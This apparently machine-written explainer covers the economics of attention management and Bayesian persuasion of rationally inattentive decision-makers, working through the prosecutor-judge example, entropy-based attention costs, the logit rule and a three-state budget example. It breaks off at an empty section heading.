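# Attention management and persuasion of rationally inattentive decision-makers

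## Background: scarce attention, persuasion by disclosure and rational inattention

Attention management, in the economics of information, means restricting or arranging information to change what a decision-maker attends to. In a typical case, a deputy minister must decide by Friday whether to extend a vaccination programme. The department holds forty relevant papers, about 600 pages in all, and the minister has two free hours to read. A private secretary picks six of the papers and puts one of them on top. Even if every page is accurate, the selection can settle the decision, because the minister will never see the other thirty-four papers and will skim most of the six.

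Economists study what the private secretary should put in the folder if the aim is a good decision, and what the private secretary will put in if the aim is to get the programme extended whatever its merits. Both questions involve the same two parties. The *sender* is the person, organization or AI system that chooses what information to make available. The *receiver* is the decision-maker, who chooses how much of that information to absorb and then acts. The tools for analysing them come from two literatures, on persuasion and on inattention, that developed separately. A problem that Herbert Simon described in 1971 underlies both.

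### Simon's argument

Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on how organizations make decisions, gave a talk that year entitled "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". It began with a story about rabbits, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints. Simon's neighbours had bought a pair, the pair had multiplied, and a world rich in rabbits had become poor in lettuce. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

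Simon concluded from this that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it. He urged friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. Likewise, if an analyst spends 24 hours on a briefing and sixty officials each spend an hour reading it, the readers together spend two and a half times as long on it as the analyst.

Organizations tend to forget that attention is scarce. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, cites Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much higher-capacity line printers. Apparently nobody considered whether the people receiving the messages, including the foreign minister, could read faster too.

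In the passages collected in *Information and Attention*, Simon argues that designers of an information system in an information-rich world should begin with how much information it will keep away from other people, rather than with what it will supply, as they usually do. A new office or computer saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. It can do this by storing material that others would otherwise have to receive, or by turning that material into something that takes less time to read. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, trace their work to Simon's call for "intelligent information-filtering systems".

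Simon treated the filter mostly as an engineering problem, but the other speakers on the panel were warier. Martin Shubik pointed out that one can swindle unwary stockholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand, so true information can conceal things when there is enough of it. Karl Deutsch wanted some redundancy in organizations so that no single bottleneck could eliminate a relevant fact. Both remarks, which Caulfield also reproduces, raise the question of what the filter's operator wants, which Simon's design rule leaves open.

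### The prosecutor and the judge

Forty years later, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out what a sender with its own aim would disclose. In their leading example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The *state*, the unknown fact on which the right action depends, is guilt or innocence. The judge's *prior*, the probability she assigns to guilt before any evidence arrives, is 30%. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth.

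The law requires the prosecutor to report the investigation's full outcome, so the prosecutor cannot lie. But the prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Kamenica and Gentzkow represent this design as a *signal*, a rule fixed in advance that gives the probability of each message in each state.

Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them. With *full disclosure*, a signal that reveals the state exactly, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. Under the best signal for the prosecutor, all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones get the report "guilty", and the remaining 40 get the report "innocent". Half of the defendants reported "guilty" are guilty, so the judge's *posterior*, the probability of guilt she holds after reading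 that report, is exactly one half, and she convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions, twice as many as under full disclosure.

The judge therefore convicts 60 of 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge takes the action the sender prefers, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If 29 innocent defendants received the false report instead of 30, the posterior probability of guilt would rise slightly above one half, so the judge would no longer be indifferent and would convict 59.

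Of the judge's 60 convictions, 30 are correct, as are all 40 of her acquittals, so she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right. She would also get 70 right by acquitting everyone. Although her verdicts depend on the prosecutor's signal, *decision quality*, the receiver's expected payoff from the action alone, is 0.7 with or without it, compared with 1 under full disclosure.

The prosecutor's signal is a *garbling* of full disclosure, meaning a less informative version that a clerk could produce from the original messages without knowing anything more about the case. The clerk would leave every "guilty" report unchanged and relabel a random three in seven of the "innocent" reports as "guilty". Garbling can also be unintentional, as when a reader skims half of an accurate paper.

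The prosecutor's ability to persuade depends largely on *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself to a signal before learning the state. A prosecutor who could look at the results first and then choose what to report would report "guilty" every time. The judge would expect this and ignore the report, and there would be no convictions. Commitment makes the prosecutor persuasive because it rules out distorting the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider only senders who have this commitment. In a ministry, the nearest equivalent is a standing rule about what goes into the folder, written before the papers come in. A private secretary who reads all forty papers and then chooses has much less commitment.

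### Why posteriors average to the prior

The prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions because a signal sorts defendants into piles without changing how many are guilty. The share of guilty defendants in each pile, weighted by the pile's size, must therefore average to the 30% the judge started with. In this case, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A sender can therefore raise a rational receiver's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others.

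Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, and they prove that every such distribution can be produced by some signal. They construct the signal by setting the probability of a message in a given state equal to the posterior on that state after the message, times the overall frequency of the message, divided by the prior on that state. For the message "guilty" when the defendant is innocent, this comes to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

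The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly, without specifying the witnesses or laboratory tests that produce them. The prosecutor wants to convict the largest possible group in which at least half of the defendants are guilty. Only 30% of all defendants are guilty, so the group should include all of them and an equal number of innocent defendants. If *p* is the share of defendants convicted, then 0.5*p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.6.

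The general method goes by the name of *concavification*. Draw a graph of the sender's payoff, *v*(μ), against the receiver's posterior μ. For the prosecutor it runs flat at 0 until μ reaches one half and then jumps to 1. By mixing two posteriors in the right proportions, the sender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph. So stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The height of the string above the prior μ₀ is the best that any signal can achieve:

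V(μ₀) = max E[*v*(μ)], over all distributions of posteriors for which E[μ] = μ₀.

The prosecutor's string has height 2μ until μ reaches one half, and height 1 after that. At the prior of 0.3, the string is at 0.6 and the graph is at 0. The sender gains from a signal exactly when the string lies above the graph at the prior. If the prior had been 0.6, the string and the graph would both have been at 1, and the prosecutor would have gained nothing by investigating.

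The same holds for an analyst who wants an official to approve a programme, when the official will approve it if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the official would reject the programme without further evidence, the analyst's best choice is a lenient pilot study, which all good programmes and a fair number of bad ones would pass. If the official would approve it anyway, the analyst has no reason to commission a study.

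### Paying for what one learns

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge absorbs every report in full, but Christopher Sims, a macroeconomist at Princeton, had earlier observed that most people encounter far more information relevant to their economic choices than they respond to. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he modeled people whose actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of limited capacity. He wanted to explain why people and firms respond to news slowly and somewhat randomly. Macroeconomists had reproduced that pattern with elaborate delays and adjustment costs. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims argued that limited attention could in principle reproduce it with many fewer free parameters.

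*Rational inattention* is the assumption that the receiver chooses what to ignore by weighing the cost of attention against the benefit of better decisions. This *attention cost* is private to the receiver and rises with how much the receiver learns. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), describes the sequence of events. The receiver first picks an information strategy, which can take any form, such as being precise about some things, vague about others and uninformative about the rest. The receiver then gets a message, bears the attention cost, forms a posterior and acts. People in this theory make mistakes, but they have some choice about which ones. In courtroom terms, the receiver starts from full disclosure and selects a garbling of it.

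To put a price on attention one needs a unit, and Sims took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The *entropy* of a yes-or-no question measures how uncertain the answer is. If "yes" has probability *p*, then

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

measured in bits. It is 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. *Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy: the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors.

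At a prior of 0.3, the judge's entropy is 0.881 bits. Under the prosecutor's signal, it falls to 0 after the report "innocent" and rises to 1 bit after the report "guilty", so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits. The mutual information between report and truth is therefore 0.281 bits, a little under a third of the 0.881 bits that full disclosure would carry. A "guilty" report leaves the judge less certain than she was before she read it, which is possible because an informative signal has to reduce entropy only on average.

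Now suppose each bit of information the deputy minister absorbs has an attention cost of 0.5. The deputy minister thinks the vaccination programme is equally likely to work or fail, and gets a payoff of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. *Net payoff* is decision quality minus attention costs. The deputy minister could read nothing, read until certain, or stop somewhere in between.

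| How much the minister reads | Decision quality | Bits absorbed | Attention cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Enough to be right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.661 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At this price, reading everything is no better than reading nothing, and the minister does best to stop at an accuracy of 80%. Each additional percentage point of accuracy takes more bits than the last. At 80%, the next point costs about 0.01 in attention, the same amount it adds to decision quality. The minister would read on to an accuracy of 94% if the decision mattered twice as much, or stop at 67% if a bit cost twice as much instead.

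A prior that leans far enough toward one action can lead a decision-maker to ignore the evidence altogether. If each bit of information processed lowers the minister's payoff by 1, the only posteriors worth acquiring information to reach in this problem are one third and two thirds. A minister who starts at 30% is already below one third, and so reads nothing and rejects the programme, even though the complete evidence is available and would show, three times in ten, that rejection is a mistake.

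Mutual information belongs to a wider family of *posterior-separable* costs. A cost is posterior-separable if one can attach a number *c*(μ) to each posterior and obtain the cost of a signal by averaging those numbers:

C = E[*c*(μ)].

For mutual information, *c*(μ) is the price per bit times the prior's entropy minus the posterior's. Lipnowski and colleagues use a simpler member of the family, in which *c*(μ) is a constant times the squared distance between prior and posterior. With the constant set to 1, *c*(μ) is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for a move from even odds to 80–20, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for a move to certainty. The family is convenient because the string works here too. If we subtract *c*(μ) from the payoff of the best action at each posterior and stretch a string over the resulting graph, the string's height at the prior is the receiver's highest net payoff.

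The choice of cost function within the family changes the predictions. Under the squared-distance formula, reading everything has a cost of 0.5, as in the table, but the minister now stops at an accuracy of 75%. If the constant is halved, the minister reads until certain. Under mutual information, the minister never reads until certain, however small the positive constant, because the last gain in accuracy always adds more cost than benefit.

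Mutual information has proved the right measure for modems and telephone lines, but Sims's case for applying it to people rests largely on intuition and simplicity. Sims was careful to limit its scope to information that is already available and only needs to be read. The measure is a poor guide to the cost of finding things out. If the odds are even beforehand, a drug company's chief executive gets exactly one bit from a clinical trial and exactly one bit from stepping outside to see whether it is raining, though the trial costs far more.

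Models also differ in how they limit attention. The 2003 model gives the agent a fixed capacity, whereas Maćkowiak and colleagues mostly deduct a constant amount from the agent's payoff for each bit. A receiver with a fixed capacity decides only how to allocate it, but one who faces a deduction per bit also decides how much to read in total, which a sender may be able to influence.

### A selected folder and a partial reader

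The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example takes in everything the prosecutor discloses without effort. Sims's agent needs attention to learn, but full information is available and nobody has selected it strategically. Both theories study the choice of a garbling of full disclosure, which the sender makes in Kamenica and Gentzkow and the receiver makes in Sims.

The private secretary garbles the department's forty papers down to six, and the deputy minister then garbles those six. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the receiver can absorb any garbling of what the sender provides, but nothing beyond it. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, describe the sender's problem as whether to give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary". They point out that disclosure to an inattentive boss affects both the boss's action and the boss's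 attention.

A sender who ignores the effect on attention may design a report that the receiver won't read. The judge reached 70 just verdicts with the prosecutor's report and could have reached as many without it, so she would leave it unopened if reading it took any effort.

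## Identifying the attention limit the receiver faces

A decision-maker won't open a briefing that offers no benefit, and may read only part of one that does. How much they read depends on how much effort attention takes and what exactly requires that effort. Anyone designing or evaluating a briefing has to identify this attention limit before working out what the briefing should contain, because the same briefing can lead to different decisions under different limits.

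### The logit rule

The natural starting point is a receiver who can learn anything, in any form, but whose payoff falls by a constant amount λ for each *nat* of mutual information. A nat is the unit obtained by using natural logarithms in the entropy formula, and it equals about 1.44 bits. Using nats makes the algebra simpler than using bits.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how a rationally inattentive receiver chooses from a list of actions. To justify the entropy-based measure of attention, they imagine a receiver who learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same amount of attention. The expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in the entropy of the receiver's beliefs, so the measure roughly fits a minister who questions an aide before making a decision.

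They first remove the messages from the problem. A receiver who distinguishes two messages but takes the same action after both has wasted attention. At the optimum, each action therefore corresponds to a single posterior, and the receiver's strategy is fully described by *P*(*i* | *s*), the probability of taking action *i* in state *s*. *P*(*i*) is the overall probability of that action, averaged over the states, and *u*(*i*, *s*) is its payoff in state *s*.

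Now shift a little probability toward action *i* in state *s*. Decision quality rises at the rate *u*(*i*, *s*), and the attention cost rises at the rate λ ln[*P*(*i* | *s*) / *P*(*i*)]. If the difference between these two were larger for one action than for another, the receiver could do better by shifting probability between them. So the difference must be the same for every action the receiver ever takes in that state. Since the probabilities also have to sum to one,

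*P*(*i* | *s*) = *P*(*i*) exp[*u*(*i*, *s*)/λ] / Σⱼ *P*(*j*) exp[*u*(*j*, *s*)/λ].

Without the weights *P*(*i*), this is the *logit* rule, which economists had long used to describe choices such as the one between a bus and a train. They usually derived it by assuming that people evaluate each option with a random error from one particular distribution, which nobody had clearly justified. Matějka and McKay derive the rule from the cost of attention, and the weights reflect the receiver's prior beliefs. If the options look alike before the receiver reads anything, the weights are equal and cancel.

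They do cancel for the deputy minister with even odds on the vaccination programme and a payoff of 1 for the right decision. The probability of being right is then

exp(1/λ) / [exp(1/λ) + 1].

At a price of 0.5 per nat, this is 7.39/8.39, or 88%. At a price of 1, it is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The minister starts with ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Being right 88% of the time leaves 0.365 of them, so the minister has absorbed 0.328 nats, at a total cost of 0.164. Being right 73% of the time leaves 0.582, so the minister has absorbed only 0.111 nats, at a total cost of 0.111. When the price doubles, the minister takes in about a third as much information and loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. (The price of 0.5 per bit in the earlier table comes to 0.72 per nat, which gives the 80% found there.)

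The weights matter when the minister initially favours one option. Suppose the minister gives the programme a 30% chance of working, and each nat of information reduces the minister's payoff by 0.5. The minister still reads until the posterior is either 12% or 88%, and is right 88% of the time. But most of the mistakes are rejections of good programmes. The minister rejects 30% of the programmes that would have worked and extends only 4% of those that would have failed. If each nat reduces the payoff by 1, the minister is right 73% of the time, barely more than the 70% from rejecting every programme unread, and extends just 16% of the programmes that would have worked. In that case, a minister with a prior below 27% would not read at all.

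The rule also gives zero weight to any option that another option beats in every state, so adding such options to a submission to make the favoured one look moderate has no effect on this receiver. Listing one programme twice under different names has no effect either, as long as the receiver knows that the two are equivalent. Under the ordinary logit rule, the duplicate would draw choices away from every other option. Adding a distinct option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because it can give the receiver a reason to learn something that favours the existing one.

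### A fixed capacity or a price

Suppose the minister has a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats instead of facing a price. The minister uses all of it and is right 88% of the time, the same as at a price of 0.5. An observer who saw only this kind of decision could not tell which limit the minister faced. Matějka and McKay note that their formula still holds under a fixed capacity if λ stands for the *shadow cost* of attention, the extra payoff from one more unit of capacity.

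A fixed price per nat and a fixed capacity lead to different behaviour when the decision changes. If the stakes double, a minister who faces a price of 1 per nat goes from being right 73% of the time to 88%, because doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving the price. A minister with a fixed capacity of 0.111 nats stays at 73%, and only the shadow cost doubles. Behaviour also differs if a second, unrelated decision of the same kind arrives in the same week. At a price of 0.5 per nat, the minister is right 88% of the time on each. With a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats, the minister has to divide it between the two decisions, and accuracy falls from 88% to 78% on each.

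A fixed capacity suits an official who reads in a secure room that closes after forty minutes, or in the car between two engagements. A constant cost per nat suits one who can take the papers home or cancel a meeting, but has other uses for the time. Most officials are probably somewhere in between, and can spare two hours easily but a third only with great difficulty. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a marginal cost that rises in this way reasonable in many settings. For any single decision, the logit formula still holds, with λ as the cost of the last nat.

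This choice matters a lot for a well-meaning sender because withholding information can improve the receiver's decisions when attention takes effort, as Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) proved in *Attention Management*, but never when the receiver's attention capacity is fixed.

### Learning from data or deciphering a message

So far, we have assumed that the minister's effort goes into learning about the programme. Lipnowski and colleagues make the same assumption and interpret it as describing someone who processes available data. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) illustrates it with a pharmaceutical company that decides how much research on its drug to publish and a doctor who reads some of it. In this example, the doctor's effort depends only on how much she reads, and she can ignore the rest of the published research without effort.

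Bloedel and Segal instead charge the receiver for working out what the sender's message was. If *S* is the state, *X* the message and *M* what the receiver makes of it, the cost is proportional to

I(*X*; *M*) = I(*S*; *M*) + I(*X*; *M* | *S*).

The first term on the right is what the receiver learns about the state. The second is what the receiver learns about the noise in the message, which has no value for the decision but still uses up attention.

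The difference can be large. Suppose an adviser tells the minister either "extend" or "reject", and is right 80% of the time. Attention costs 0.5 per bit, at which the minister wants to be right exactly 80% of the time. If the cost applies only to learning about the programme, the minister absorbs all the advice and is right 80% of the time, at a cost of 0.139, as in the earlier table.

If deciphering the advice is costly, knowing for certain which of two equally likely words the adviser used takes one bit. Of that bit, 0.278 concerns the programme and 0.722 concerns the adviser's errors. Full attention would cost 0.5 but raise decision quality by only 0.3, so the minister listens only partially. Acting on the word the adviser used instead of the other word raises the chance of being right from 20% to 80%, so the stakes are 0.6. Under the logit rule, the minister then identifies the word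 correctly 70% of the time and makes the right decision 62% of the time. Fully understanding an adviser who was never wrong would also take one bit, but the minister would have more reason to listen and would be right 80% of the time.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, call their own case "communication" and the other "delegated information acquisition". A minister who listens to an oral briefing or reads a dense memo line by line is in the first case. One who searches the department's figures on a screen for whatever bears on the decision is closer to the second. Many briefings contain both, such as a two-page memo with a data annex, so the analyst has to ask which part the minister actually uses.

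In the communication case, noise takes up attention only if it is mixed with the content. An aide who picks the font at random does not increase the attention required, because under mutual information the reader can ignore the font without effort. Real readers may find this harder. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that with some other attention costs the sender can benefit from simplifying or complicating a message's language without changing its content. An online retailer, for example, might change only the colour of a product description.

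### Reading selectively or taking in the whole report

In both of these models, the receiver can garble the report in any way, for example by reading the cost estimates closely and skipping the history of the programme. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, Dall'Ara (2024) lets the receiver choose only a level of effort *e* between 0 and 1. With probability *e*, the receiver takes in the whole message. Otherwise the receiver learns nothing and acts on the prior. The effort can be mental or a payment, such as a subscription fee.

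If a report reveals the truth about the vaccination programme, seeing it raises the minister's chance of being right from 50% to 100%, so effort *e* is worth 0.5*e*. If that effort lowers the minister's payoff by 0.5*e*², the best choice is *e* = 0.5, and the minister is right 75% of the time. A flexible reader whose payoff falls by 1 per nat is right about as often, 73% of the time, but always comes to the meeting moderately confident, whereas this minister is certain half the time and has no idea the rest of the time.

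They also differ in how they treat a report that contains nothing useful. A flexible reader absorbs it without effort, since there is nothing to learn. In Dall'Ara's model, a given level of attention takes the same effort whatever the report contains, so a minister who expects an empty briefing doesn't attend to it.

Dall'Ara acknowledges that this is less general than letting the receiver learn flexibly, but the model can handle an audience whose attention costs and outside options the sender does not know. This matters for the later question of when a sender gains from censoring good news. The model fits a ten-minute diary slot that the minister either keeps or misses better than it fits a folder with headings and an index, because the folder lets the minister go straight to the page on costs.

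In all of these models, the receiver chooses how to pay attention after learning how the sender designed the report but before learning its findings. None of them exactly describes a minister who glances at the conclusion and then decides whether to read the rest.

### Why borderline cases are harder

In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) describe it as a well-known limitation of mutual information that states matter only through their payoffs. Two similar states are therefore no harder to tell apart than two very different ones.

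Suppose that the programme is worth extending if the vaccine is more than 50% effective, and that its true effectiveness is equally likely to be 10%, 49%, 51% or 90%. The minister again gets 1 for a right decision, and a nat costs 0.5. The logit rule predicts that the minister extends the programme 12% of the time when effectiveness is 10% or 49%, and 88% of the time when it is 51% or 90%. In practice, anyone reading trial results could easily tell 10% from 90% but might never tell 49% from 51%. In laboratory tasks, the *psychometric curve*, which plots how often people give a certain answer against the strength of what they are shown, usually rises gradually in an S shape.

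The problem is smaller if borderline mistakes do little harm. Extending a programme at 49% effectiveness probably does little, and if the payoffs reflect this, even mutual information predicts a gradual change in behaviour. The objection matters where borderline mistakes are as harmful as any others, as they might be when a legal threshold determines whether the department has to pay compensation.

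Bloedel and colleagues' remedy is a cost they call *nested Shannon entropy*. The analyst first sorts the states into nests of similar states. The receiver learns which nest contains the true state, then learns about the states within it, and the two steps can have different costs per nat. For example, 49% and 51% could share a nest, with each of the other two figures in its own. If the cost per nat is 0.5 for the first step and 1 for the second, the minister extends the programme 12%, 27%, 73% and 88% of the time as effectiveness rises. However, the analyst has to decide which states are similar, and if the nests and costs can be chosen freely, the model can fit a wide range of behaviour after the fact.

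Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from a different principle, that information has a constant marginal cost. Reading two independent reports of the same quality should cost twice as much as reading one. Mutual information violates this. With even odds, a first report that is right 80% of the time carries 0.278 bits. A second, independent one adds only 0.182 bits, because the reader has less left to learn, so it costs a third less to read although it is just as long. Their alternative is

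C = Σ β(*s*, *t*) D(*P*ₛ ‖ *P*ₜ), summed over all pairs of different states *s* and *t*.

Here *P*ₛ is the distribution of messages in state *s*, and *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how strongly the messages tend to favour *s* over *t* when *s* is true. Divergences from independent reports add up, so the second report adds as much to the attention cost as the first. The analyst can set a high β for pairs of states that are hard to tell apart, such as 49% and 51%. The reader never becomes certain under this cost function, because ruling out a state would make a divergence infinite.

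### How fast attention rises with the stakes

There is a second complaint, which concerns incentives. Bloedel and colleagues cite perceptual experiments in which people often respond less to higher rewards than mutual information predicts. The class of costs they propose, *f-information*, leaves room for this. It measures how far the message distributions in the various states lie from a single reference distribution α, chosen to be as close to all of them as possible. If messages are equally likely in every state, they all coincide with α and the cost is zero. In a simple subclass, the cost is

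C = min over α of Σₛ π(*s*) Σₘ α(*m*) φ[*P*ₛ(*m*)/α(*m*)],

where π(*s*) is the prior probability of state *s*, *m* runs over the messages and φ is a convex function. Mutual information corresponds to φ(*x*) = *x* ln *x* − *x* + 1. Other choices of φ lead to rules that resemble logit, with a different function in place of the exponential and with α in place of the weights.

One such choice is φ(*x*) = *x* − 1 − ln *x*, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Both are limiting cases of the α-divergences, a one-parameter family studied in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026). For the minister with even odds, the accuracies are as follows.

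| Attention limit | Payoff of 1 for a right decision | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity of 0.111 nats | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Reversed divergence, price 1 | 71% | 81% | 89% |
| Mutual information, price 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Squared distance, constant 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

All four limits give almost the same accuracy at the lowest stakes, so an analyst who calibrated them on routine decisions could not choose between them. At four times those stakes, their accuracies range from 73% to 100%. This flexibility complicates the analysis, because mutual information is the only posterior-separable member of this subclass. For the others, the analyst cannot simply assign a value to each posterior and take the concave envelope.

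The exact form of the attention cost may not matter for many purposes. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that any model with noisy information predicts random mistakes, and most models of costly learning predict that people respond more closely to the facts when the stakes rise. The exact logit formula depends on the entropy-based cost. A recommendation about a briefing is therefore safer if it relies only on the general predictions than if it depends on the minister being right 88% of the time rather than 81%.

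### Matching a model to a receiver

Records of an official's decisions are not enough to identify any of these limits. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, gives the example of someone who picks an orange when an apple is also available. The choice shows a preference for the orange only if the person noticed the apple. Likewise, a minister who rejects seven programmes in ten may dislike such programmes or may not have read about them. Caplin recommends recording how often people choose each action *in each state*. For a ministry, this means going back to old decisions and adding what turned out to be true in each case.

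With such a record, the sender can use the logit rule in reverse to infer the receiver's price per nat from their accuracy. If both options were equally likely to be right beforehand and *q* is the share of right decisions, the price per nat is the payoff at stake divided by ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. An official who was right in 80 of 100 decisions, at a payoff of 1, has an implied price of 0.72. But with only 100 decisions, sampling error means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and the implied price from about 0.5 to a little over 1. Few officials make even 100 comparable decisions whose results later become clear, so the pattern of their mistakes will often be more useful than trying to estimate the price precisely.

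| Observable fact about the receiver | Model that fits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy does not rise with the stakes, and falls when another large file arrives | Fixed capacity |
| Reading time and accuracy rise with the stakes, and one file does not crowd out another | Price per unit of attention |
| Looks things up in the underlying evidence and skips what does not bear on the decision | Cost of learning the state (Lipnowski and colleagues) |
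| Depends on one memo or oral briefing, and often misremembers what it recommended | Cost of deciphering the message (Bloedel and Segal) |
| Afterwards knows either the whole report or none of it | Choice of effort only (Dall'Ara) |
| Makes as many mistakes in clear cases as in borderline ones, at equal stakes | Mutual information |
| Makes most mistakes in borderline cases, even when they are costly | Nested Shannon entropy, or a separate price for each pair of states |
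| Accuracy rises with the stakes, but more slowly than the logit rule predicts | Another form of f-information, such as the reversed divergence |
| Decides differently when only the wording or layout changes | A cost of deciphering the message other than mutual information |

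## Choosing what to show when sender and receiver want the same decision

Suppose the private secretary has no agenda and wants the decision the minister would make after absorbing all forty papers. The two still disagree about how much the minister should read. The minister stops when the next page would take more effort than it is worth, while the secretary cares only about the quality of the decision and would like the minister to go on. The secretary may therefore have a reason to hold back some papers, even though the minister can always skip whatever is not worth reading.

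The secretary can't make the minister read, but can choose what is available to read. In 2020 Lipnowski and colleagues proved that if there are only two states, a well-meaning sender can do no better than full disclosure, whatever the actions, the payoffs and how much effort attention takes. They also proved that with three or more states, withholding some information improves the receiver's decision in some problems.

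### Why full disclosure is best with two states

The minister in the earlier example thinks the vaccination programme is equally likely to work or fail, gets 1 for the right decision and faces an attention cost of 0.5 per bit. Given the full file, the minister reads until 80% sure. If the secretary instead supplies a report that is right 70% of the time, the minister absorbs all of it and is right 70% of the time. If the report is right 90% of the time, the minister absorbs only enough of it to be right 80% of the time, which is the most that any report can achieve.

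The reason is that, above the prior, the string stretched over the graph of the minister's net payoff at each posterior runs straight between 20% and 80%, the posteriors at which the minister stops reading. Beyond those points the graph falls below the extension of that line, so if a report would move the minister to 90%, the minister does better by reading it less closely and stopping at 80%. Every signal the minister will read in full therefore keeps the posterior between 20% and 80%. Any such signal is a garbling of what the minister would have learned from the full file, so it can't lead to better decisions.

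The argument works because a belief about two states is a single number, which can only go up or down. Bloedel and Segal reach the same result for a receiver who has to decipher the sender's message. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) also finds a difference between two states and three. AI advice that people see before doing their own research can lower decision quality with three states but never with two.

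The number of states matters here, not the number of actions, and a yes-or-no decision can easily involve more than two states. The minister can only extend or reject the programme, but it could be excellent, mediocre, poor or harmful. Bloedel and Segal give examples with two actions and three states in which full disclosure is not the best choice.

### A budget decision with three states

A third state gives the receiver more than one thing to learn, so they have to decide what to read about as well as how much to read. The sender can then withhold information on one question to make the receiver attend to another. Lipnowski and colleagues worked out the best way to do this in a model with states −1, 0 and 1. Their example is a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is "false", "uncertain" or "true". The minister could face the same problem when setting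 a budget.

Suppose the right change to the programme's budget is a cut of £1 million (−1), no change (0) or an increase of £1 million (1), each with a prior probability of one third. The minister can choose any change *a* from −1 to 1. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen change and the right one, so cutting £500,000 when nothing should change gives a loss of 0.25. Decision quality is minus the expected loss. The attention cost is *k* times the sum of the squared differences between the prior and posterior probabilities of the three states.

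With squared losses, the minister's best choice is the average of the three answers, weighted by their probabilities. A minister who is 60% sure of an increase and 40% sure of no change adds £600,000. A minister who has read nothing makes no change and has an expected loss of 2/3.

The secretary need only consider signals that the minister would read in full, which makes finding the best one much easier. If the minister would garble a report by skimming it, the secretary could hand over the garbled version instead. The minister would read all of that version, because every way of skimming it was already available with the original report, and would make the same decision. The secretary therefore needs a test for whether the minister will read a signal in full.

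Consider two messages that lead to posteriors *v* and *v*′ and to choices *a* and *a*′, and suppose that they arrive with frequencies *w* and *w*′. If the minister stops telling them apart, the expected loss goes up by

[*ww*′/(*w* + *w*′)] (*a* − *a*′)²,

and the attention cost goes down by

[*ww*′/(*w* + *w*′)] *k* Σₛ (*v*ₛ − *v*′ₛ)².

The factor in front is the same in both, so the minister keeps the two messages apart when

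(*a* − *a*′)² ≥ *k* Σₛ (*v*ₛ − *v*′ₛ)².

Lipnowski and colleagues call the square root of the left side the *choice distance* and the square root of the right side the *psychological distance*. They prove that, for a signal without redundant messages, only neighbouring pairs need checking once the messages are ordered by the choices they lead to. If the minister has no reason to merge any two neighbours, the minister has no reason to skim in any other way.

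Under full disclosure, the messages "no change" and "increase" lead to choices that are 1 apart. The minister is certain of the state after either message, so the probabilities of two states differ by 1 and the squared distance between the posteriors is 2. By the test, the minister keeps the messages apart only if 1 ≥ 2*k*, so *k* must be at most 0.5. The messages "cut" and "increase" lead to choices that are 2 apart, but the squared distance between the posteriors is still 2. Telling them apart therefore brings four times the benefit for the same effort, and the test becomes 4 ≥ 2*k*, which holds for any *k* up to 2.

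A minister with a *k* of 0.7 who has the full file therefore reads only to learn the direction of the change. To this minister, half of the "no change" cases look like cuts and the other half like increases. After reading, the minister is two-thirds sure of one extreme and one-third sure of no change, and moves the budget by £667,000. This is off by a third when the budget should have moved and by two thirds when it should have stayed the same. The expected loss is 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 0.222. The attention cost is 0.7 × 0.222 = 0.156, which gives a net payoff of −0.378.

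### Making the middle report less certain

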